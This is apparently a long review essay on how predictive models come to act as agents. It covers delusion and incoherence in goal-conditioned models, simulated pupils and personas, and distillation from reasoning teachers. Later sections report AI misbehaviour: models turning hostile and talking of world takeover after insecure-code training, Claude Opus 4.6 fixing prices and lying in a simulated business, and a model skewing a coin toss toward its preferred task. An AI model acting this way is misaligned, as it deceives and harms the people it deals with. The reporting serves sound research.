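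In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper may output "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing. People who name a paper's author have usually looked it up, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

According to Ortega and colleagues, this bias persists no matter how much data the model has or how flexible it is. They propose to correct it by having the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows their own choice at each point. Recorded demonstrations alone can't supply those choices, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a different action.

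Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on its own actions and their results, which requires no expert. Once the records include the simulated trader's losses, an accurate predictor assigns a 50% probability to a profit after a trade. The results have to come from outside the model, however. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is simply added to the training text, further training will only confirm the model's delusions.

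### The three-card game

The example of predictor-policy incoherence is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A player who opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever they choose afterwards. A player who opens with a diamond but chooses a heart in either later round loses.

The players in the training data choose every card at random. One in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half open with a heart, and half of those win. The overall win rate is 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

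Software now asks a perfect predictor which card comes first, given that the game ends in a win. By Bayes' rule,

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3.

The conditioned model thus opens with the worse card two times in three. If it opens with a diamond, it plays the rest of the game perfectly and always wins, because only two more diamonds are compatible with a win. The probability of a diamond opening is still only 1/3, because it is based on how random players continue rather than on how the model does, and random players win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond.

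Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe the problem as a confusion about who makes the later choices. The model favors actions that would lead to success if the players in the data made those choices, whereas a good player would choose actions that lead to success given how he or she will actually play later.

The conditioned model wins 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, well above the random players' 3/8. Unlike with the chess models trained on weak players, lowering the temperature would make this model worse. If it always took its most likely card, it would open with a heart and win half its games.

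The same mistake can make a model play worse than the few experts in its data. Suppose 1% of the players always play three diamonds and win every game, while the other 99% play at random. Most of the winners are still lucky random players, so a predictor conditioned on winning opens with a diamond 35% of the time and wins 68% of its games.

If the records identified the experts, the user could ask for an expert's next card instead of a winner's, and the model would play three diamonds. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect the weakness to matter on tasks where the prompt cannot single out competent agents. In chess models that take a player's rating as input, the rating singles them out.

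### Conditioning again on the model's own games

Retraining corrects the predictions of later moves. The conditioned model plays many games, a new predictor learns from them, and the software conditions the new predictor on winning. Repeating this in the three-card game gives the following series.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned once | 1/3 | 2/3 |
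| Conditioned twice | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Conditioned three times | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Conditioned four times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the better opening less likely, and the whole gain comes from the second and third cards. After that, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each later round doubles the odds of a diamond opening.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general for tasks with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that the player either gets or does not get at the end. Write π₀ for the starting policy and define each later policy by

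π_{k+1}(a | s) = P(a | s, success), computed for an agent that follows π_k.

If π₀ gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation, the policies converge to an optimal one. In a one-step task, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a) · P(success | a)^k, so the probability of the best action approaches 1. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards from the last step. The final choices improve regardless of what happens earlier, and once they have converged, the choice before them can be treated as a one-step task.

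The assumption about π₀ is necessary because an action whose probability starts at zero stays at zero. If no player in the data had ever followed one diamond with another, retraining would never produce the winning line. A small starting probability is enough in theory but can take a long time to grow. If one action succeeds 60% of the time, and another succeeds 50% of the time but starts out a thousand times as common, the first needs 38 rounds to become as common as the second.

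*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that essentially the same update converges, including in environments with randomness. Both proofs assume that each round computes the new probabilities exactly. A network trained on a limited number of games only approximates them, and those games may never include a rare winning action. For several related training methods, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a little randomness to a deterministic environment changes the resulting policies only slightly.

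Karwowski and Douglas also show that when each action has a fixed effect on the situation, as in the card game, repeated retraining can be equivalent to conditioning the original predictor on a stricter requirement. Four rounds of retraining give the same policy as conditioning the random players once, on the requirement that their sequence of cards would win four times in a row. Three diamonds always meet that requirement, and a heart opening meets it one time in 16. The odds in favour of a diamond are therefore 1/8 to 1/32, or 4 to 1, as in the table.

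### The padlock

To test whether retraining removes delusions, Douglas and colleagues built a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn until they match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten constant positions but not the other five.

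When an expert flips the last necessary switch, the lock opens. The model treats its own flips as if they were an expert's, though they are partly guesses, so it expects the lock to open when it usually won't. Douglas and colleagues measured this false confidence as the KL divergence between the model's predictions about whether the lock is open and the correct probabilities. They then retrained the model on its own games, labelled as successes or failures. For comparison, they trained another model only on random play for the same total number of steps.

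| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not given | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the model's false confidence but hardly improved its success. A player who is unsure about five switches does best to keep trying new combinations. Flipping each of the five once passes through at most 6 of their 32 combinations, which would open 19% of locks. Both expert-trained models scored slightly below that, which suggests that even the retrained one rarely tried the remaining combinations.

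The padlock experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the theory does. In this experiment, training on outcomes corrected the model's predictions about its actions but did not much improve its strategy. Nearly all the skill came from the experts' games, which raised the success rate more than three-hundredfold over random play.

### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested for incoherence using tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random. They trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, then conditioned it on winning. They recorded 10,000 of the conditioned model's games, in which it always moved first, trained it further on them, and repeated the procedure. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The results below are averages over four runs.

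| Model | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on winning, moving first | 0.7125 | 0.8225 | 0.8325 |
| Conditioned on winning, moving second | 0.6150 | 0.6775 | 0.6825 |
| Not conditioned, moving first | 0.5725 | 0.7250 | 0.7675 |

After one round, the unconditioned model scored 0.7250. As expected of imitation, this was close to the 0.7125 scored by the conditioned player whose games it had just learned to predict. Conditioning this improved predictor on winning raised the score again, to 0.8225, as the theory predicts.

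The second round added only 0.01. A perfect first player would score close to 1 against a random opponent, so progress slowed well short of the optimum. The theorem guarantees that optimum only with exact conditioning and unlimited rounds, but the experiment used an approximate network and two rounds.

It is also unclear whether the model improved by becoming more coherent. Douglas and colleagues measured incoherence by how much conditioning on victory changed the model's play. For the first player, this measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem implies only that incoherence vanishes in the limit, so the rise does not contradict it. But training on a player's more successful games should improve play whether or not incoherence had been holding the player back.

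Karwowski and Douglas later refined the measure, because a policy can be consistent with its own future behaviour without being optimal. They computed it exactly for 140 small, randomly generated decision problems with between 4 and 122 situations each. Over four rounds of retraining, incoherence fell as reward rose, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the fall and the rise. The policies were tables of probabilities rather than trained networks. Karwowski and Douglas describe the missing experiment, which is to train a sequence model on a game such as chess with a controlled mix of players and compare its choices with the exact answers to both questions.

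### Which limits more data can remove

Larger models and more demonstrations of the same kind do not remove either weakness, because the model already predicts its data accurately. Training on the results of the model's own actions can remove both. Retraining Searchformer on its own successful traces was similar, as is the reinforcement learning that turns base models into assistants.

The optimization gained this way is no longer inherited from the predicted agents. In the three-card game, every player in the original data chose at random, yet the series of policies approaches perfect play. The improvement comes from selection by the game's payoffs, and the random players provide only a starting point that includes every move. Douglas and colleagues present the work partly as a step towards understanding how superhuman agents might arise from predictive models. They expect both weaknesses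 to fade as a model trains further on its own output.

Incoherence can sometimes be overcome without new experience. If the predictor already knows how each sequence of cards turns out, asking it the stricter question or searching explicitly over its predictions could find the three diamonds. Delusion can't be overcome by further calculation from the trader's records, because every trade in them made a profit and so they don't show that an uninformed guess loses half the time. To learn that, the model has to observe what happens when it acts without the signal, unless it has other information about how the market works.

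Ortega and colleagues add that delusion matters little when the visible record nearly determines the hidden facts. If the log had included a news feed that explained most of the expert's trades, the predictor could have inferred the signal from the feed. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much of the demonstrators' knowledge is missing from the data.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest using the weaknesses for safety. Developers could design training data so that a powerful model misjudges what it can control, or which long plans it could carry out, and therefore doesn't try. The proposal is speculative, and given the convergence theorem, later training the model on the results of its own actions might remove the protection.

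### Evidence from language models

The small games lack much of what language models have, including prompts that can specify an expert and text in which writers explain their reasons. Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to future work. Later experiments have tested related effects but not the exact failures in the card game and the padlock.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), a language model played poorly against the weakest level of Stockfish from boards that began with 20 random moves. One possible explanation is that such an opening looks like the work of weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. Adding a "skill vector", a direction in the network's activations that separates strong players from weak ones, raised the win rate on these boards by up to 2.6 times but helped only slightly on normal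 boards. The model evidently could play the random boards better than it did by default, much as Maia-2 could play better than its weakest personas did.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect when a model's context contains its own mistakes. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

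The models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct, got worse. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a predictor, since whoever made many mistakes in a document will probably make more. As with incoherence, the model predicts an agent less competent than the model could be, but here the cause is the model's apparent past behaviour rather than a forecast of its later choices.

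The effect persisted in larger models but disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This fits the claim that training on outcomes weakens a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Another explanation, from Sinha and colleagues, is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. Deleting the earlier history also reduced the effect in ordinary models, so the experiment does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

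The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add 1 to a written counter kept it accurate over runs where the harder running total had failed.

A closer parallel to hidden knowledge is a language model that learns from a teacher given extra information, such as the solution to a problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this method, takes from robotics the rule that the extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees when it runs, and harmful if the student has to assume it. The harm does not always occur. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked how often a student's output revealed information that only its teacher had received, and found no increase during training.

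## Human characters played by language models

Maia-2 blunders when its input describes a weak player, even in positions where it finds the best move for a strong one. By the same logic, a language model asked to portray a ten-year-old should make a ten-year-old's mistakes. Teachers who practise on simulated pupils and developers who test software on simulated users rely on the model making such mistakes. In recent tests, however, AI assistants have been much better at portraying people's tastes than the limits of their abilities.

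### A reading test for ten-year-olds

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with Norwegian schoolchildren. In their data, 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about short texts. They asked six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and warned in the prompt that the pupil "may not always answer correctly".

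| Test-taker | Correct answers | Distance from pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 68.7% | – |
| A second group of pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The last column compares the distributions of individual scores, where 0 means they are identical. Random guessing matched the pupils' distribution more closely than any model did, and the most accurate models matched it least closely.

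The voting effect seen in chess could explain part of the gap, if the models always gave the answer that most pupils would choose. The sampling temperature of 0.7 can't explain the gap by itself. On a two-option question that 68.7% of pupils get right, it would raise a calibrated predictor's score only to about 75%, so the models must already have given the correct answers very high probabilities. Questions that most pupils get wrong would help distinguish the explanations, because a model that gives the majority answer would get them wrong, while a model that can't set its knowledge aside would still get them right.

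Balog and Bakken had more success with an alternative design that gives the model less information. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, as a stand-in for a child's working memory, and then answers using only those statements. This brought the simulated scores significantly closer to the real ones.

Other researchers have reported the same problem. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the instruction to know only part of a subject. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils. The researchers selected only conversations in which a reviewer had found the pupil departing from its assigned knowledge, so the sample doesn't show how common these departures are.

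*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reviews research that found that prompts that weaken a model can reduce its accuracy without reliably reproducing learners' errors. Limiting the search of the chess engine Stockfish similarly made it weaker without making its play more human.

The effect also predates the current assistants. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, simulated crowds answering general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's guesses vary widely, but with several of the more advanced models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right number. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

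### Whose ability limits the character

An exact predictor would portray each person at their own level of ability, because giving a pupil too many right answers raises the prediction loss. The reading test shows that current assistants don't do this reliably when the prompt only describes the person.

The network's ability also limits its characters. A network that cannot find a proof cannot write it, even when playing a great mathematician. Marks and colleagues compare the network to a novelist whose character claims that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. They attribute some of the stranger errors of AI assistants, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the second cause, the network's inability to play the character well.

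A character's ability may also depend on what the model has learned about people like that character. If a model overestimates ten-year-olds, its simulated pupils will be too able even if it suppresses its other knowledge perfectly. A researcher could test this by having the model forecast what share of pupils will choose each answer, then comparing those forecasts with the answers it gives in character. If the forecasts are accurate but the simulated pupils answer nearly every question correctly, the model has learned how children perform but doesn't apply that knowledge in character.

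Evidence on whether expert personas improve a model's answers is mixed. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles, including many occupations, on 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve overall accuracy compared with giving no role. But in one of the experiments that Andreas reviewed, attributing the answers to "Professor Smith" made a model considerably more truthful.

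The two results are compatible if a persona helps only when the model would otherwise portray someone less careful. Assistant training may already have made a careful, knowledgeable speaker the default, leaving an expert prompt little to improve. The prompt affects which of the network's abilities appear in the output, but it can't supply a fact the network never learned.

### AgentPersonaBench

Many traits do not require a model to hide what it knows. For example, a vegan and a meat-eater can be equally good at ordering dinner. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such traits affect what a model does when nobody mentions them.

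The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each task starts with a profile of an invented person, in which the trait being tested is one of hundreds of details. The model then does an everyday task in that person's place. It may fill in a questionnaire, hold a conversation, use a website or operate a desktop program. The instructions never mention the trait or that the task is a test.

In one example, a language model plays a vegan ordering a meal. The questionnaire version has three questions, each with two plant-based dishes and two meat dishes, so random choices would pass 12.5% of the time. In the conversation version, the other speaker keeps suggesting animal products. In the website and desktop versions, software checks the ingredients of the final order. Simple rules like this decide 78.5% of the benchmark's checks, and a language model judges the rest.

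Huang and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers. The table lists some of them, with the share of tasks in which each met every requirement.

| Model | One trait | Several traits | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7% | 82.8% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.1% | 62.4% | 70.1% |
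| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (no desktop tasks) | 64.8% | 36.4% | 50.5% |

The best models keep to most traits, but less consistently than these averages suggest. Huang and colleagues ran 140 single-trait scenarios in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of them in any one setting but only 64.3% in all four, and the older, lighter GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four. In a task about a person who distrusts social media, Astra and Opus 5.5 set up a new device competently but chose photo-sharing and public-feed apps, which didn't suit that person.

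Huang and colleagues use the term "capability intrusion" for cases where a model shows ability that its character shouldn't have, such as a simulated schoolchild who spontaneously solves formal algebra. This example is an illustration, not a measured result. The benchmark scores traits rather than ability, so it can't show how often such intrusions happen.

Stronger GPT-6 models keep to a persona's traits more often, but in a reading test, stronger models are worse at imitating schoolchildren. A network can therefore combine one person's aims with abilities that the person lacks. The resulting character would pursue those aims more effectively than the person would, although the extra ability could still come from other people in the training data.

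### Base models as simulated people

Comparing an assistant with the base model it came from can show whether later training causes these failures. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven such pairs, using models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model continued real conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs, and dialogues between two people working on a task together.

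Kang and colleagues treat a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, much as Andreas does. In effect, the model first samples a speaker who fits the conversation and then samples what that speaker says next. Training an assistant interferes with the choice of speaker, because developers want the same voice in every conversation.

An exact predictor has the same average loss on human text as on its own samples, because both come from the same distribution. The base models came close to this. The assistants predicted their own output very well and human writing much less well, which means that their output was concentrated in a narrow part of what people write.

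A short description also leaves most of a person unspecified. Two runs that start from the same few traits may produce people who differ in every other respect, just as a model playing twenty questions can name different objects on different runs. Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of someone's own conversation could get a base model to imitate that particular speaker, and that it avoided the stereotypes that descriptions tend to produce.

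Base models sometimes wander off the subject and may lose track of what a person wants in a long conversation. The researchers therefore built "tandem" models, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant picks one without editing it. These gave the best overall results. This filtering adds selection for whatever the assistant judges to fit the conversation.

These tests all measure resemblance to human dialogue, not ability. They suggest that a base model might portray a ten-year-old's reading more accurately than an assistant does, but a small base model might also score 69% simply because it reads poorly. A fair test would have to show that the same model answers correctly when the prompt implies that the character reads well.

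### Choosing goals without instructions

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which players have to choose their own goals, whereas a vegan's profile largely determines what the vegan should order. Brewing each of six potions requires the right sequence of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, the player picks a potion, tries a sequence and learns whether it worked. A surprise test then covers all six recipes, so a player who keeps repeating one known recipe does well in the game but badly on the test.

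Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models in a potion-brewing game. People brewed the potion they were aiming for on 40% of turns and got 64% right when tested on the six recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their performance dropped sharply in the test because they had mostly reused recipes they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than people throughout, and Centaur, a model trained specifically on psychology experiments, did worse in most respects. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human choices and learned nearly every recipe, but its runs varied less than people did.

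The researchers then told Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to act as participants in the original study and described its conditions, including that participants were university students. These instructions had little effect. Gemini's choices even became less repetitive than people's, and it rotated through the potions more consistently than before.

One reason may be that the description contains almost no information about which potion a student would choose. The network has to infer the choice from what it has learned about students, or fall back on its usual behaviour. Molinaro and colleagues compare repeating known recipes to reward hacking, which means exploiting an easy source of positive feedback. Reinforcement learning might have taught the models this habit, but the experiment can't establish that because it did not include the assistants' own base models. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning,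 and the main results come from models released in 2025.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that an assistant's goals belong mainly to the character it plays, which they call the Assistant. In their persona selection model, prediction training teaches the network a wide range of characters, and later training on example conversations acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is.

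Suppose that 1% of the characters who could be the Assistant are malicious. A malicious character answers an ordinary programming request with insecure code half the time, and the others do so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one training example with insecure code raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. The network would then predict malicious behavior from the Assistant even in conversations that have nothing to do with programming.

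In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to answer simple coding requests with insecure code began to express wishes to harm humans or take over the world, although none of the training examples contained such wishes. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain it by noting that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely than other people to have hostile aims.

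A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it openly, the resulting models were not broadly misaligned. A helpful character would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, so these examples would hardly change the odds in the calculation above.

Studies of the networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o in which researchers found a pattern of activity that controls much of the misaligned behaviour, and made that behaviour more or less common by strengthening or weakening the pattern. The same pattern appears when the network reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have drawn on an existing kind of character. Another study found that base models already contain a direction in their activations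 that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. In base models, this direction seems to represent helpful, professional people.

This makes it plausible that narrow training can change a character's aims even when the training data doesn't demonstrate the new aims. It is much weaker evidence about optimization pressure, because a model can output a plan to take over the world without being able to carry out any part of it. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't fully support the strictest version of their idea, in which later training only reweights existing characters. They warn that researchers may overestimate how much assistants reuse from prediction training, since the patterns left over from it may be the easiest to interpret.

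### Agency outside the character

The masked shoggoth and the operating system are the two ends of a range of views about whether the network has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility they call a router. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users talking. The network might learn a simple rule for switching between characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then favor longer conversations, even if none of the characters wanted them. That tendency would come from the developer's training, not from any person the network had learned to predict.

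One experiment suggests that a model's preferences may also affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message to continue in which a user promises to toss a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability puzzle if it lands heads or with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it tended to favour the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities.

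The words belonged to the user, so a model that was only simulating a coin toss should have treated both outcomes alike. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced another character's text, or later training may have given the network a preference that belongs to no character. The result resembles the persistence expected of a goal of the network's own, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

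Other behaviour is evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view. Outside the chat format, assistants usually continue documents much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it treated the sentence as part of a programming file and completed the file. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations are conclusive.

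### Planning a rhyme

A network can pursue a goal better if it looks ahead, wherever the goal comes from. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a small example in poetry, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and examined the network before it began the second line. Its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible final words for that line.

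Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The researchers had detected a word before the model wrote it, and had changed the words leading up to it by altering its representation. Jenner and colleagues obtained the same combination of evidence for the chess network.

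The switch to "habit" shows that the network had an alternative available, as a network that searches would. But the alternatives were two rhyming words, and the experiment did not show the network estimating the result of choosing each one or comparing how good the lines would be. The look-ahead also covered only one line of verse, while a character who deceives a customer or runs a business has to anticipate consequences over many more steps.

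### What reinforcement learning obscures

Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to be an assistant after it learned to predict text, so its planning of rhymes could come from either stage. Planning would help a model predict human poets, because they choose their rhymes in advance, but only the same test on the base model would show whether training on prediction alone is enough to produce planning.

Reinforcement learning similarly complicates the evidence about ability. Developers reward assistants for correct answers, which could make a simulated pupil too accurate even if the base model had portrayed children well. Reinforcement learning also complicates the evidence about goals, because it can make a network goal-directed with no person to imitate. Networks starting from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, without any human games.

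Marks and colleagues expect assistants to reuse characters from prediction training, because adapting an existing character is a simpler way to meet a later training objective than building goal-directed behaviour from nothing. It is unclear how much new ability the later training adds. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original data. In another, small models seemed to gain a new ability to solve hard chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could produce agency outside any character. However, they saw no sign that their account was becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers substantially expanded this training.

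When told to maximize profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Human managers have done both, so the model may have been playing a ruthless manager, but reinforcement learning could also have taught it to pursue any assigned target by whatever means worked. These explanations are hard to separate. Giving its base model the same business and a description of a ruthless manager would help, if the base model could stay in the role for long enough.

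## Language models trained on the output of other AI systems

Claude Opus 4.6 may have learned to fix prices from human managers or from reinforcement learning. A new model trained to predict its transcripts would learn the behaviour either way. Developers often train language models like this, using a method called distillation, in which a student model learns to predict the outputs of a teacher model. If reinforcement learning has improved the teacher, the demonstrator level includes that improvement, even if no person demonstrated the skill.

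### Copied style without copied ability

Early results suggested that students inherit little of a teacher's skill. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and instruction following, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers' ratings did not show this difference clearly. The paper concluded that a company with a powerful base model could protect its lead, because rivals could copy its assistant's style but not its ability.

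One likely reason is that a finished answer contains little of the computation that produced it. Chess networks trained on Stockfish's best moves had a similar handicap. By 2025 developers had better base models to use as students, as well as teacher models that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

### How a reasoning model becomes a teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how one such teacher gained its skill. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. For each question, the software sampled 16 responses, scored them mainly on whether the final answer was correct, and made the better-than-average responses more likely. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other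 approaches. DeepSeek then added example conversations and more reinforcement learning to produce the final model, R1.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual way of passing such skill to a student:

1. Give the teacher problems with known answers.
2. Record each response in full, including the reasoning.
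3. Discard the responses whose final answers are wrong.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining text, token by token.

The student is trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss, so it receives no reward for correct answers. It has to predict the teacher's mistakes as well as its corrections, much as the Countdown models had to predict recorded searches.

Step 3 adds some optimization pressure of its own by keeping only correct responses. This filter adds about 0.3 bits if the teacher solves a problem 80% of the time, and 4 bits if it solves the problem once in 16 attempts. On problems that the teacher usually solves, nearly all the pressure in the training data therefore comes from the teacher.

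### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning on them. The table lists five of these models and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The tests cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming. All scores except the Codeforces ratings are percentages for a single attempt.

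| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
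| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not given |

Every student scored below the teacher on every test, but the larger ones came close on mathematics. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% against 9.3%), but it did worse on the science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and on LiveCodeBench. A small network may copy a way of working through a problem more easily than it stores the facts that a science question requires.

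Voting can raise a student's score above its teacher's single-attempt score, as it raised the chess models above the players they imitated. When the 7B student answered each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83.3%, compared with 79.8% for one attempt by R1. But R1 scored 86.7% when it voted too. The student's advantage over a single R1 attempt came from removing its own random errors, which took 64 attempts per problem.

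The 32B student also did far better than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces, while the student could learn from responses that a much larger model had discovered. But DeepSeek's report notes that someone has to train the teacher first, and that progress beyond the teacher may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

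*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this explanation with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a high k reveals abilities that the model rarely shows. The 7B student solved more problems than its base model at every k tested. By contrast, the paper found that a small model trained with reinforcement learning stayed within what its base model could already do. Distillation thus seems to have both added to the student's abilities, at least on these problems, and made its existing ones more reliable.

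### Where stronger teachers stop helping

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models (the students) on the reasoning of 11 teachers, using the same 5,000 mathematics problems each time. The table covers seven of the teachers and only the largest and smallest students. Scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

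| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 18.2 |

All 55 students scored below their teachers. Among teachers that scored above about 82, a higher-scoring teacher did not reliably produce a better student. The smallest student learned most from Qwen-3-8B, although that teacher scored 8.6 points below R1. The two GPT-OSS models, which come from a different family, were poor teachers for every student despite their high scores.

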